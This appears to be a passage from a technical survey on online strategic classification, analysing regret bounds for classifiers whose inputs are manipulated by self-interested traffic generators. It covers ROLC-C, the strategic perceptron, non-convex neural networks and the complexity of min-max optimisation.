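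A positive result holds if the loss depends only on the current move and the m moves before it. Li and colleagues' generators satisfy this with m = ξ. The method is to divide the rounds into batches of s, play one model throughout each batch, and pass the batch's average loss to an ordinary online algorithm as if it were a single round. Only the first m rounds of a batch still depend on the previous batch's model. If the algorithm's standard regret over J rounds is at most R(J), and losses lie between 0 and 1, the policy regret is at most

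s·R(T/s) + Tm/s + s.

With longer batches, fewer rounds are wasted on the changeover, but the learner updates less often. If R(J) = √J, batches of about T^(1/3) rounds give policy regret of order T^(2/3). For T = 100,000 and a lag of ten rounds, the batches are 46 rounds long and the bound is about 23,900, or 0.24 per round. A learner that knows the lag can lower the bound to about 9,100, or 0.09 per round, by using batches of 342 rounds.

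Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, report that later work proved a matching lower bound of order T^(2/3) for learners that observe only the loss of their own move. They also show that policy regret and external regret can conflict. In their game, a player whose last two moves were the same earns 1/2 for repeating that move and 1 for switching. A player whose last two moves differed earns 0. Playing the same move every round earns the most in the long run, but in each round switching would have earned twice as much. The conflict disappears when both sides use stable learning algorithms, whose behaviour changes little when the opponent's last few moves change. Li and colleagues' generators are not stable in this sense, because each responds fully to a single model.

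Batching also removes only the lag in the generators' responses. Once the generators have adapted to a model, the loss in a batch is that model's loss on their responses to it, and the underlying algorithm still has to minimise this loss.

### What the theorem for ROLC-C bounds

ROLC-C, the algorithm that Li and colleagues designed for clairvoyant generators, minimises this loss directly. It relies on the closed form of the best response, x̂ = x − Ab/(2γ), where A is the weight matrix, b lists the generator's preferences and γ sets the cost of manipulation. In each round, after the feedback delay of τ rounds, it does the following:

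1. It receives the true label of an old flow and learns whether the flow was malicious.
2. If the flow was honest, it computes the usual gradient, as ROLC-NC would.
3. If the flow was malicious, it recovers the true features by adding Ab/(2γ) to the features sent, using the weights from that round. It then computes the gradient of the cost with the formula for the response substituted in, so that the features vary with the weights.
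4. It takes a gradient step from its current weights and projects the result onto the allowed set.

ROLC-C thus needs b, γ and a reliable record of which flows were malicious. A sender's preferences and costs would be much harder for an operator to observe than a flow's true class.

In the one-feature game from the start, the generator's best response was x̂ = x + 2w, so in round 2 an ordinary flow with true feature −0.5 sent 0.5 to a classifier with w = 0.5. If the recorded feature is treated as fixed, the hinge loss is 1 + 0.5w, with slope 0.5. If the generator's response is included, the loss is 1 − 0.5w + 2w², with slope 1.5 at w = 0.5. With this extra information, ROLC-C would lower the weight three times as far as it would using the recorded feature alone, because a larger weight also gives the generator a reason to move further.

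The comparator also changes when the data react to the model. Over the three rounds of that game, the best fixed weight on the recorded features was w = 1, with a total loss of 1.5. If the generator had faced w = 1, it would have sent 1.5, and the total loss would have been 2.5. The best fixed weight when the generator responds to it is 0.625, with a total loss of about 2.22. Since the learner lost 3, its external regret was 1.5 and its Stackelberg regret was about 0.78.

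Li and colleagues prove that ROLC-C has

Regret(T) ≤ 2Z√(κQₙ² + (1 − κ)Qₘ² + 4τB)·√T.

Here κ is the share of honest rounds, Z the largest allowed size of the weight matrix, Qₙ and Qₘ the limits on the gradients in honest and malicious rounds, and B the larger of Qₙ² and Qₘ². If the two limits are equal, the bound has the same expression as the one for ROLC-NC. Qₘ is usually larger because the gradient in malicious rounds includes the change in the response. In the one-feature game, with weights and true features of size at most 1, Qₙ is 1 and Qₘ is 5. With half the rounds honest and a delay of 10, the bound after 100,000 rounds is about 20,100, or 0.20 per round.

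The paper gives one definition of regret for all its algorithms, which computes the comparator's cost on the recorded features. But the first line of the proof for ROLC-C computes the cost of a comparator matrix A in a malicious round on the features x − Ab/(2γ), which are the response to A itself. This generally differs from the cost of A on the recorded features, which were a response to the learner's matrix, so the proof is sound only if "regret" means Stackelberg regret. The theorem for ROLC-NC therefore bounds external regret and the theorem for ROLC-C bounds Stackelberg regret, and neither bound implies the other.

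### A linear classifier with a non-convex cost

The theorem for ROLC-C assumes that the cost in malicious rounds is convex in the weights once the response is included. This can fail for a linear classifier at the default settings of Li and colleagues' experiments, which are b = (1, 2, 4, 8), γ = 0.8, and a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows this.

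Take a malicious flow with a single feature, whose true value is 0 and whose true class is 1. Let all weights be zero except the weight u for class 4. The generator sends

x̂ = 0 − 8u/(2 × 0.8) = −5u.

The score for class 4 is then u × (−5u) = −5u², and the other scores are 0. The hinge loss adds 1 for class 2, 1 for class 3 and max(0, 1 − 5u²) for class 4, so the total cost is

2 + max(0, 1 − 5u²) + 0.1u².

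The function equals 2 + 0.2 + 0.016 = 2.216 at both u = 0.4 and u = −0.4. At the midpoint, u = 0, it equals 3. It is therefore not convex, because a convex function could not exceed 2.216 there.

The loss falls as u moves away from zero in either direction because the generator's objective partly coincides with the classifier's. The generator's objective is to avoid class 4, and the flow does not belong in that class. Whatever the sign of u, the generator moves its feature in the direction that lowers the class-4 score, which helps the classifier. At u = 0 the feature does not affect the scores, so moving it does not help the generator.

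Other true features do not restore convexity, since the class-4 term near u = 0 becomes 1 + ux − 5u², which curves downwards just as much. The calculation is the same for flows of class 2 or 3. For a flow of class 4, the cost is non-convex in the weight v for class 1. It equals 2 + max(0, 1 − 0.625v²) + 0.1v², which is 3 at v = 0 but about 2.87 at v = ±0.5. The convexity assumption therefore fails in every malicious round at these settings, provided the allowed set includes small weights of both signs. Cross-entropy is also non-convex in the first example, where the cost is 1.386 at u = 0 and 1.254 at u = ±0.4. A heavier penalty on the weights would restore convexity, but it would have to be 50 times the default to make even the first hinge cost convex in u.

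If every flow is like the first one and the learner starts with all its weights at zero, every generator sends 0. ROLC-NC and ROLC-C then both compute a gradient of zero and never change the weights. No fixed model has a total loss below 3 on the recorded features, so the external regret is zero. However, a fixed model with a weight of about 0.338 for each of classes 2, 3 and 4 would have led every generator to send about −3. Those three classes would then have scored −1, which removes the hinge loss and leaves a penalty of about 0.034. The Stackelberg regret is therefore more than 2.96 per round. The algorithms are unlikely to get stuck at zero, because they start from random weights and any non-zero u would drift away from zero here. But the regret proof depends on a zero gradient showing that the learner has found the best model, which it no longer does.

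ROLC-C was the more accurate algorithm in most of the experiments. Its theorem cannot explain this, because the experiments did not satisfy the theorem's assumption.

### Conditions that restore convexity

In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) had already worked out when a linear classifier's loss remains convex once the generator's response is included. They consider two classes and a single score x·w. As in Li and colleagues' game, the generator wants a high score regardless of the label and is penalised for altering its features. The main restriction is that only generators whose true label is negative, such as spammers, may be strategic. Those with a positive label send their true features.

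Suppose the cost of shifting the features by v is f(v). Dong and colleagues require that f is convex, that it is positive for every shift other than zero, and that it is homogeneous of some degree r above 1, meaning that doubling the shift multiplies the cost by 2ʳ. They then show that the score after manipulation is

x·w + s·f*(w), with 1/r + 1/s = 1,

where f*(w) is the largest net gain available to the generator, that is, the maximum of w·v − f(v) over all shifts v. This function is always convex, being a maximum of functions that are linear in w. For a squared-distance cost, r and s are both 2. In the one-feature game, a generator facing w = 0.5 had a net gain of 0.25 and raised its score by 0.5, as the formula predicts.

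For a strategic generator with a negative label, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 + x·w + s·f*(w)), which is convex. With a positive label, the signs reverse and the loss contains −s·f*(w), which is concave. This term caused the problem in the calculation above, where manipulation lowered the loss. Dong and colleagues' argument also covers the logistic loss.

They treat positive generators as honest partly on principle. If everyone is strategic, the best spam filter may work well only when legitimate senders also doctor their messages, and few operators would want that. For network traffic, the assumption of honesty is plausible but not certain, because an application that deserves priority may well adjust its packets if it would otherwise not get it.

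The conditions on the cost are fairly loose. They allow any norm raised to a power above 1, including when the features first undergo an invertible linear transformation. Such a transformation could represent some of the links between traffic statistics that Li and colleagues' formula leaves out. But if the cost is proportional to the distance, benefit and cost both grow in proportion to it, and the generator either stays where it is or gains without limit by moving further. The same happens if a useful change of features has no cost.

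The learner still needs a gradient after convexity is restored. Dong and colleagues' learner is not given the true features or the costs, which may differ between generators. It can compute the gradient as usual for honest flows, but for strategic ones it has only the loss it incurred, so it uses a method that Flaxman and colleagues introduced in 2005. It plays randomly perturbed weights w + δS, where S is a random unit vector, and estimates the gradient as (d/δ)·loss·S, where d is the number of features. On average this equals the gradient of a slightly smoothed loss, but single estimates are very noisy.

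The resulting Stackelberg regret is of order √T if no generators are strategic and √d·T^(3/4) if a fixed share of them are. Without d and other constants, the average regret per round after 100,000 rounds is about 0.003 in the first case and 0.056 in the second. The learner learns more slowly than ROLC-C because it does not know the generators' costs. It needs no separate record of who was malicious, because the true label shows which flows could have been manipulated, but unlike ROLC-C, it receives that label immediately.

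### Generators that care only about the label

In the threshold example, the generator wants priority and gains nothing from scoring above the threshold, so its behaviour jumps as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.6 it raises its score by 0.2, but at 0.61 it gives up and sends 0.4.

Dong and colleagues' restriction does not help against such a generator. The second flow has a negative label, so its hinge loss at threshold θ is max(0, 1 + x̂ − θ). At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6, the generator moves exactly to the threshold and the loss is 1. At 0.7, it does not move and the loss is 0.7. A convex loss would be at most 0.85 at 0.6, the mean of the losses at 0.5 and 0.7. Chen and colleagues give a similar example with a deserving flow and their classifiers h and h′. The flow's loss is 0.99 under h and 0.875 under h′, a mean of 0.9325, but it is 0.9625 under the average of their weights.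 Chen and colleagues leave open whether any useful surrogate loss is convex against these generators.

Their own algorithm, Grinder, does not use gradients. It assumes that the learner knows the greatest distance δ that a generator can move its features. If a generator sends x̂, its true features lie within δ of x̂, so anything it might have sent to another classifier lies within 2δ of x̂. The learner can therefore work out the loss of every classifier whose boundary is more than 2δ from x̂. Grinder uses this to split the set of classifiers into ever smaller regions, and picks a region at random in each round, favouring those with low estimated losses.

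Grinder's Stackelberg regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors that depend on the size of the smallest region, and Chen and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, Grinder did better than a standard algorithm that ignores this structure, though its results worsened as δ grew. But it has to compute the volumes of high-dimensional regions, which is computationally hard. Even with a fast way to compute them, its running time is of order Tᵈ. That is infeasible for Li and colleagues' 100 features, so the result mainly shows that the data contain enough information to learn from.

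Much faster learning is possible if some linear classifier separates the true data perfectly. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) adapts the perceptron, a classic algorithm that changes its weights only after a mistake, adding the features of a sample it wrongly rejected or subtracting those of one it wrongly accepted. Suppose some weights w* give every positive sample a score of at least 1 and every negative one a score of at most −1, and no sample's feature vector is longer than R. On unmanipulated data, the perceptron then makes at most R²‖w*‖² mistakes, however long it runs.

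Manipulation can destroy this guarantee. Let B = (0, −1) be positive and C = (−0.5, −1) negative, and let generators move their points by up to 0.5. With weights (1, 0), C moves to (0, −1) and the perceptron wrongly accepts it, which changes the weights to (1, 1). B is now too far from the boundary to reach it, so the perceptron wrongly rejects B, which changes the weights back to (1, 0). If C and B keep alternating, the perceptron is wrong in every round. Yet the weights (1, 0.5) would classify both correctly under manipulation, since only B can reach the boundary.

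The recorded data in this example are one point, (0, −1), repeated with alternating labels, so no fixed classifier can be right more than half the time on them. A learner with zero external regret could therefore be wrong in half the rounds, even though a perfect classifier was available.

Ahmadi and colleagues make two changes for generators that can move a distance of at most α:

- The classifier accepts a sample only if it lies at least α beyond the old boundary. Samples that can just reach the new boundary are then those that the old one would have accepted without manipulation.
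- When the classifier wrongly accepts a sample that lies exactly on the new boundary, where manipulated samples end up, it moves the sample back by α before using it in the update. The learner cannot tell how far the sample really moved, but assuming the maximum is safe.

Each mistake then increases w·w* by at least 1 and ‖w‖² by at most (R + α)². After M mistakes, w·w* is at least M and ‖w‖ is at most (R + α)√M. Since w·w* cannot exceed ‖w‖‖w*‖, M is at most (R + α)²‖w*‖². With R = 1, α = 0.5 and a distance of at least 0.1 between the true samples and the boundary, the bound is 225 mistakes, compared with 100 for honest data. The Stackelberg regret, counted in mistakes, never exceeds this bound, which does not depend on T.

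If α is unknown, the learner can search for it, which increases the bound by a logarithmic factor. The learner can tell that its estimate is too high if a sample falls strictly between the old and the new boundary, because no rational generator would stop there, and that it is too low if it makes too many mistakes. If each feature has its own cost of manipulation, the bound grows by a factor of about d + 1, and the learner has to know the costs in advance, except in special cases.

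*Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) unifies the versions for known costs in a single algorithm that also covers other distance measures. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) shows that a linear classifier with a suitably shifted threshold makes the same predictions on manipulated samples as the unshifted classifier makes on unmanipulated ones. Guarantees for unmanipulated data therefore carry over to manipulated data, in this case for samples drawn from a uniform distribution.

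Perfect separation is a strong requirement for real traffic. When honest data are not perfectly separable, the perceptron's guarantee weakens gradually, and the number of mistakes depends on the hinge loss of the best linear classifier. Ahmadi and colleagues could not prove a similar guarantee for strategic generators, and they give examples in which their algorithm fails.

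## Why the regret proof fails for a neural network

The regret bound for linear classifiers depends on the loss being convex in the weights. Two ReLU units are enough to break this condition. Give each unit one trainable weight and add up their outputs:

N(x) = max{0, w₁x} + max{0, w₂x}.

At the weights (1, −1), the first unit passes on positive values of x and the second turns negative values positive, so N(x) = |x|. At (−1, 1), the units swap roles and the function is the same. At the midpoint, both weights are 0, so the output is 0. For a priority flow with x = 1, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − N(1)) is therefore 0 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but 1 at the midpoint. The loss is not convex in the weights, because a convex loss that is 0 at two points cannot exceed 0 between them.

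Larger networks have the same problem. Swapping two units of a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so every good setting of the weights has many equally good copies. If the loss were convex, the average of these copies would be at least as good as each of them. But averaging gives every unit in the layer the same weights, and a layer of identical units can do no more than a single unit. So if extra units in the layer can reduce the loss, the loss isn't convex.

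### Where the proof breaks

The proof fails at step 6, which requires gₜ·(wₜ − w*) to be at least as large as the learner's excess loss, ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(w*). Suppose the learner's weights are (−0.1, −0.1) and every flow is a priority flow with x = 1. Both units output 0 and would still output 0 after any small change in the weights, so the gradient is zero. The learner's loss is 1 and the loss at w* = (1, −1) is 0, so step 6 would require 1 ≤ 0. Because the gradient is zero in every round, gradient descent never changes the weights. Its regret after T rounds is T, even though the sum of gₜ·(wₜ − w*), which steps 1 to 5 bound, is 0.

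Other starting weights would have avoided this trap, and a failed proof does not rule out a better algorithm. *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* (Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan, 2019) considers another standard method, follow the regularised leader, which in each round plays the weights that minimise the past losses plus a penalty on large weights. With convex losses, the penalty keeps the learner from jumping back and forth. The paper argues that the penalty does not help even for a single ReLU unit with the squared loss (max{0, wx} − y)². The unit outputs 0 whether wx is −1 or −0.000001, so a weight near zero is no better a compromise between positive and negative x than a weight far from zero.

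An adversary that sees the learner's weight can exploit this. Let y always be 1, and let w lie between −1 and 1. If the learner's weight is positive, the adversary sends x = −1, and otherwise it sends x = 1. The unit then outputs 0 and the learner loses 1 in every round. A fixed weight of 1 loses 1 only in the rounds with x = −1, and a fixed weight of −1 loses 1 only in the others, so one of the two loses at most T/2 over the T rounds. The learner's regret is therefore at least T/2, however it chooses its weights. Without the ReLU, the loss would be (wx − 1)². A fixed weight of 1 would then lose 4 whenever x = −1, and a fixed weight of −1 would lose 4 whenever x = 1. If the two inputs were equally common, a fixed weight of 0 would do better than both, because it would lose only 1 in each round.

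The argument is the same as for the loss that counts errors, and *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) credits it to Cover. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) states the general conclusion that no deterministic learner can make its average regret vanish on non-convex losses.

### A generator that follows the weight

A network with one trainable weight can do much worse than in the last example. Let the network score a flow by

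|x − w| − 0.05, with w between 0 and 1.

Two ReLU units can compute this, because |x − w| = max{0, x − w} + max{0, w − x}. The network gives priority to every flow except those in a window of width 0.1 centred on w. After division of the score by 0.05, the hinge loss on a priority flow is

max(0, 2 − |x − w|/0.05).

This loss is 2 at the centre of the window, 1 at its edges, and 0 at any distance of 0.1 or more from the centre.

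Now let a clairvoyant generator send x = wₜ in every round, always with a flow that deserves priority.

1. The learner loses 2 in every round, or 2T in total.
2. For the feature sent in a given round, the graph of the loss against w is a triangle with height 2 and base 0.2. Its area is 0.2, so the average loss over all w between 0 and 1 is at most 0.2 in that round.
3. Over T rounds, the average total loss of a fixed w is therefore at most 0.2T, and at least one w does no worse than the average.
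4. The regret is at least 2T − 0.2T = 1.8T.

After 100,000 rounds the regret is at least 180,000. For convex losses with the same maximum slope of 20, the bound DG√T would limit it to about 6,300. Counting mistakes gives a similar result, since the learner misclassifies every flow and some fixed w misclassifies at most a tenth of them. A narrower window makes the comparison worse for the learner, because the area of the triangle shrinks with the window.

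No amount of computing power helps the learner, and neither does choosing w at random if the generator sees w before choosing x. If the generator had to choose x without seeing w, a uniformly random w would lose at most 0.2 a round on average. The random-perturbation methods discussed later rely on this secrecy. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) distinguishes more generally between an anticipatory adversary, which can use the learner's current random draw, and a non-anticipatory one, which can use only earlier draws. Against a deterministic learner, a generator that sees only old models could still compute wₜ and send x = wₜ if it knew the update rule and the data.

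This argument fails for a convex loss. Step 3 compares the learner with the average of all fixed weights. By Jensen's inequality, a learner with a convex loss can match that average by staying at w = 0.5, so the comparison could not prove any regret. A convex loss also could not have the peak. If it is 2 at wₜ, its tangent there keeps it at 2 or more on at least one side of wₜ, and the learner can tell from the gradient which side to avoid. In the moving-window example, the loss falls equally on both sides, so the slopes near the peak don't indicate which direction is better.

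### Generators with true features and costs

A real generator has a flow with true features and must spend resources to alter them, so it cannot always send x = wₜ. It also may not want to, because the generator above gets a deserving flow refused, which only a saboteur would choose.

We can remove the problem of motive by reversing the sign of the score, so that the network gives priority only inside the window, and making every flow undeserving. The hinge loss is the same function as before, and the generator now sends x = wₜ because that earns it priority.

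The limits on manipulation matter more, and how much they help depends on where the true features lie. Suppose a generator can move its feature by at most 0.1 and moves it as close to the centre of the window as it can.

- If every undeserving flow has the same true feature, the learner can put the window out of reach. A weight is safe if it is at least 0.2 from the true feature. At least one of the weights 0 and 0.5 always is, so a learner that starts at 0 and switches to 0.5 after its first loss never loses more than 2 in total.
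- If the true features are uniformly random between 0 and 1, some generators can always reach the window. The learner's expected loss is 0.6 a round when w is well inside the range, and 0.3 at w = 0 or w = 1. Some fixed w still loses at most 0.2 a round on the recorded features, so the expected external regret is at least 0.1T for every learner.
- If an adversary chooses which flow arrives next, and has flows with true features throughout the range, it can pick one whose true feature already equals wₜ. Nobody has to alter anything, and the bound of 1.8T stands.

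These are external regrets. With unlimited manipulation, the generator would have responded to any fixed w as it did to the learner, so every fixed w would also have lost 2 a round and the Stackelberg regret is zero. With random true features and limited reach, a learner that stays at w = 0 has an average Stackelberg regret that tends to zero. But if honest flows arrive in an order chosen by an adversary, their features would have been the same under any other model, so the Stackelberg regret is also at least 1.8T. For this network, an adversary that controls the order of honest traffic therefore threatens the guarantee more than one that disguises its flows.

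*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) gives a more general measure of how much limits on manipulation help. It represents the possible manipulations as a graph, in which an edge joins two feature vectors if a generator with the first can send the second. If no vector has more than Δ neighbours, a deterministic learner can keep its mistakes within a factor of order Δ of the best classifier's, and no deterministic learner can improve on that order. This guarantee is useful when manipulation is tightly limited, but weak when a generator can adjust packet sizes and timings almost continuously, because Δ is then very large. Ahmadi and colleagues' mistake bound for the strategic perceptron avoids this factor, but it requires that a linear classifier separate the true data with a margin.

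### Computing time as a separate obstacle

The moving-window example involves hardly any computing. There is only one weight, and its best fixed value is easy to find from the recorded features. The learner fails because the generator has access to wₜ before the learner receives x. A learner with secret weights can still face two other obstacles. Finding good weights may take too long, or the network may be able to fit so many patterns of labels that past flows don't help predict the next one. Unlimited computing would not solve the second problem.

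*Regret Minimization in Stochastic Non-Convex Learning via a Proximal-Gradient Approach* (Hallak, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) describes external regret as "beyond reach" for non-convex losses, for reasons of both information and computing. An informed adversary has a large advantage because the slope at one point gives no information about distant points. The best fixed model is also intractable to find in general, even offline. The version published in 2021 adds the qualification "for first-order methods", meaning those that use only gradients. This matters because a learner with secret weights and a much stronger optimiser can do better.

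Low regret is at least as hard to achieve as offline training. If the loss function is the same in every round, a learner with an average regret of ε must at some point have played weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For a general non-convex loss, finding such weights can take exponential time. Suppose the unit cube in d dimensions is divided into 2ᵈ smaller cubes with sides of length 0.5, and the loss is 1 everywhere except in one unknown small cube, where it dips to 0.75 at the centre. A learner that can only evaluate the loss and its gradient at chosen points rules out at most one cube with each unsuccessful evaluation, and with 100 weights there are more than 10³⁰ cubes.

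This example concerns functions in general, but a learner knows the formula for its own network's loss and might exploit it. In practice, gradient methods also often train networks well, so it is reasonable to ask how hard online learning would remain if offline training required no computation.

### Online learning with an optimisation oracle

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, answer this for a learner that chooses among N models, or "experts". The adversary fixes its whole sequence of moves before the game starts, so it gains nothing from watching the learner. All losses lie between 0 and 1. The learner does not know the loss function at first and can consult it in two ways, each at unit cost:

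- A value oracle returns the loss of a given model against a given move of the adversary.
- An optimisation oracle returns the best model for any weighted list of the adversary's moves. It always finds an exact optimum.

For N models, Hazan and Koren give an algorithm that uses an optimisation oracle to reach an average regret of ε in total time of order √N/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Without the oracle, the time would grow like N. They also prove that no algorithm, even a randomised one, can guarantee an average regret below some fixed constant in total time much less than √N. When the data are a random sample from a fixed distribution, the oracle allows learning in time of order log N. With 2¹⁰⁰ models, log N is about 70 and √N is about 10¹⁵.

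The lower bound comes from a search problem. A hidden function assigns a height to each corner of a d-dimensional cube and has only one peak, so every other corner has a higher neighbour. In a game between two players, each names a corner, and the player with the higher one wins. If both name the peak, the payoff is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on whether the peak's height is even or odd. The best reply to any list of corners is the highest corner among those listed and their neighbours, so the optimisation oracle can answer every query by checking only these corners and does not have to reveal the peak. Two learners with low regret would find the value of the game by playing each other, and so reveal whether the peak's height is even or odd. Aldous proved in 1983 that finding this out takes about 2^(d/2) evaluations of the height, apart from factors polynomial in d, and Aaronson later sharpened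 the result.

A corollary extends this result to continuous weights. For losses on the d-dimensional unit cube that differ between two weights by no more than the distance between them, the time needed is at least 2^(d/2) divided by a polynomial in d. Hazan and Koren state this for an average regret below 1/2, but their construction divides all the losses by √d, so the proof supports a threshold of only about 1/(2√d), which is 0.05 for d = 100. The exponential lower bound still holds, but for a smaller regret than the corollary states.

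The result rules out a universal method that turns any offline trainer into an efficient online learner by calling it as a black box, but it does not rule out methods that use the structure of a particular network. Agarwal and colleagues also remove the barrier by letting the learner add a linear term to the sum of losses it submits to the oracle, which makes the number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. The learner still needs a procedure that solves non-convex training problems.

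*Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) studies a learner that does not know its model class and can access it only through an oracle of the original kind, which returns a model with the fewest errors on submitted samples. The Littlestone dimension of a class, d, is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some model in the class fits all the data. For some classes, every learner that makes finitely many oracle calls has an expected number of mistakes on the order of 2ᵈ, even if it is randomised. For such a class with d = 10, a learner that knew the class would need to make at most 10 mistakes, while one that relied on the oracle would make on the order of 1,000. More computing time between calls would not help, because the limit comes from the information in the oracle's answers.

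*Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) counts only oracle calls, whereas Hazan and Koren count total computing time. Even for some classes of Littlestone dimension 1, a learner limited to Q calls has regret of order at least T/Q when Q grows more slowly than √T. An operator that retrained its model only 100 times in 100,000 rounds could face a regret on the order of 1,000, compared with a √T of about 316. *An Exponential Deterministic--Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (2026) shows that randomness can reduce the number of oracle calls as well as hide the learner's moves. Deterministic learners can need exponentially more calls than randomised ones for threshold classifiers on samples whose order the learner does not know.

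A less precise adversary makes the task easier, but only gradually. In *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022), the adversary picks the distribution a sample is drawn from, rather than the exact sample. The density of this distribution is at most 1/σ times that of a fixed reference distribution, so a smaller σ lets the adversary aim more precisely. In this setting, learners that always play a model from the class and come close enough to the best possible regret need a running time that grows faster than √(d/σ), where d measures the complexity of the class. That expression is only 100 for d = 100 and σ = 0.01, but it grows exponentially in d if 1/σ does.

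### Training against the worst response

An operator could try to anticipate manipulation by choosing weights w that do well against the worst features x̂ a generator could send. This is a min-max problem, in which the operator chooses w to minimise the maximum over x̂ of a function f(w, x̂). It assumes that the generator's interests are directly opposed to the operator's, which is harsher than Li and colleagues' game, where generators are self-interested.

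When f is convex in w and concave in x̂, efficient algorithms find a pair of choices from which neither side can improve by moving alone. Otherwise such a pair may not exist. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example of (x − y)², with both variables between 0 and 1. The minimiser does best by matching the maximiser's choice, and the maximiser does best by moving away, so at least one of them can always improve. The moving-window example is similar, except that the maximiser chases the minimiser. The paper also proves that it is NP-hard even to decide whether an approximate solution exists.

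Daskalakis and colleagues turn to local solutions, in which neither side can gain more than ε by changing its choice by at most δ. If the gradient of f changes at a rate of at most L, and δ is below √(2ε/L), a local solution always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them. The best-known example is computing Nash equilibria. Finding a local solution remains PPAD-complete even if f lies between −1 and 1 and L, 1/ε, 1/δ and the maximum slope of f grow only polynomially with the number of variables. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove, without further assumptions, that algorithms that can only query f and its gradient can need a number of queries exponential in the number of variables.

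Finding an approximate local solution is much easier in ordinary minimisation than in a min-max problem. In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in order L/ε queries, because each step lowers the loss by at least a certain amount until the gradient is small, and the loss cannot fall forever. In a min-max problem, the other side's step can undo this progress, and the two sides may cycle.

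The 2020 theorem's proof requires joint constraints, under which one side's choice limits what the other may choose. A classifier's weights and a sender's features normally have separate limits, so the theorem does not usually apply to them. Joint constraints account for much of the difficulty. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard under such constraints even if f is linear in each side's variables.

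Four papers from 2026 closed the gap:

- Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved in February that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each variable may range freely between 0 and 1. Earlier proofs for other games made one player imitate the other, but in a min-max problem the imitated player would try to escape. They instead build f from two hard puzzles. At any local solution, either the variables carry the right signals and solve the first puzzle, or a wrong signal reveals a solution to the second.
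- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, followed in May with an exponential lower bound on queries under separate limits. It holds even if the algorithm may compute for as long as it likes between queries and 1/ε is only polynomial in the number of variables.
- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed in June that PPAD-hardness begins with quadratic functions, even if no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms.
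- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showed in October that one variable per side is enough for a weaker kind of hardness. An algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy is unlikely to exist, and deterministic algorithms need at least on the order of 1/√ε queries. A hundredfold gain in accuracy thus costs at least about ten times as many queries, which is affordable.

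These are all worst-case results about families of functions. They make a general, efficient method for robust training very unlikely, but they do not show that any particular traffic classifier is hard to train. They also concern the case where each side makes a single choice. Suggala and Netrapalli point out that two low-regret learners with an optimisation oracle could play each other to approximate an equilibrium in which both sides randomise.

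A large penalty on manipulation can make the problem easier. If f is concave in the generator's features, algorithms can find a suitable local solution in time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of variables, even when f is not convex in the weights. A generator that maximises the loss minus γ‖x̂ − x‖² has a concave objective if the curvature of the loss in the features never exceeds 2γ. A ReLU network generally violates this condition at its corners, but a network with smooth units can satisfy it if γ is large enough.

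Even then, a local solution may be of little use to the operator. In the moving-window example, w = 0 and x = 1 form a local solution, because the loss is 0 and a small change to either one leaves it at 0. A generator that searched beyond small changes would send x = 0 and raise the loss to 2.

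## How generators respond to a curved decision boundary

A learner that aims for low Stackelberg regret has to work out what generators would send to a model it has not yet used. For a linear classifier, this is simple geometry. Suppose a generator wants priority, gains nothing from scoring above the threshold, and is willing to move its features by at most α. If the classifier refuses its flow, the generator moves its features to the nearest point on the boundary, provided that point is within α. Every generator that moves goes in the same direction, at right angles to the boundary. This in effect shifts the boundary by α, and if all generators respond, the operator can undo the shift by moving the boundary back by the same distance.

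*Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) examines curved boundaries, which neural networks usually have. It compares a classifier with its effective classifier, which maps a flow's true features to the label the flow receives after its generator responds. The effective classifier accepts a flow exactly when the original accepts some point within α of the flow's true features. Generators near different parts of a curved boundary move in different directions, so the effective boundary can have a different shape from the original.

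In their model every generator responds, including those whose flows deserve priority. In Li and colleagues' game, however, honest generators send their true features and face the original classifier, so the effective classifier describes only the malicious flows.

### What happens to each point of the boundary

Suppose α = 1, and a classifier with two features refuses every flow inside a square with sides of 4 and accepts the rest. Generators within 1 of an edge can get out, which leaves a refused square with sides of 2. Most points on an old edge correspond to a single point on a new edge, 1 unit directly inwards. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld call this one-to-one mapping and regard it as the typical case.

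The last stretch of each old edge before a corner has no effect on the new boundary ("wipeout"), because generators that could only just reach it have a shorter way out through the neighbouring edge. Each new corner also corresponds to two points on the old boundary, one on each edge ("collision").

If the classifier instead accepts only flows inside the square, the accepted region grows. Each corner changes from a single point to a quarter-circle arc of radius 1 ("expansion"), because every generator within distance 1 of the corner can reach it.

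A formula describes the smooth parts of the boundary. The signed curvature κ at a point is 1/r, where r is the radius of the circle that fits the boundary best there. It is positive where the accepted region bulges outwards and negative where the refused region does. Manipulation adds α to the radius of an accepted disc and subtracts α from the radius of a refused one, so the new curvature is

1/(1/κ + α) = κ/(1 + ακ).

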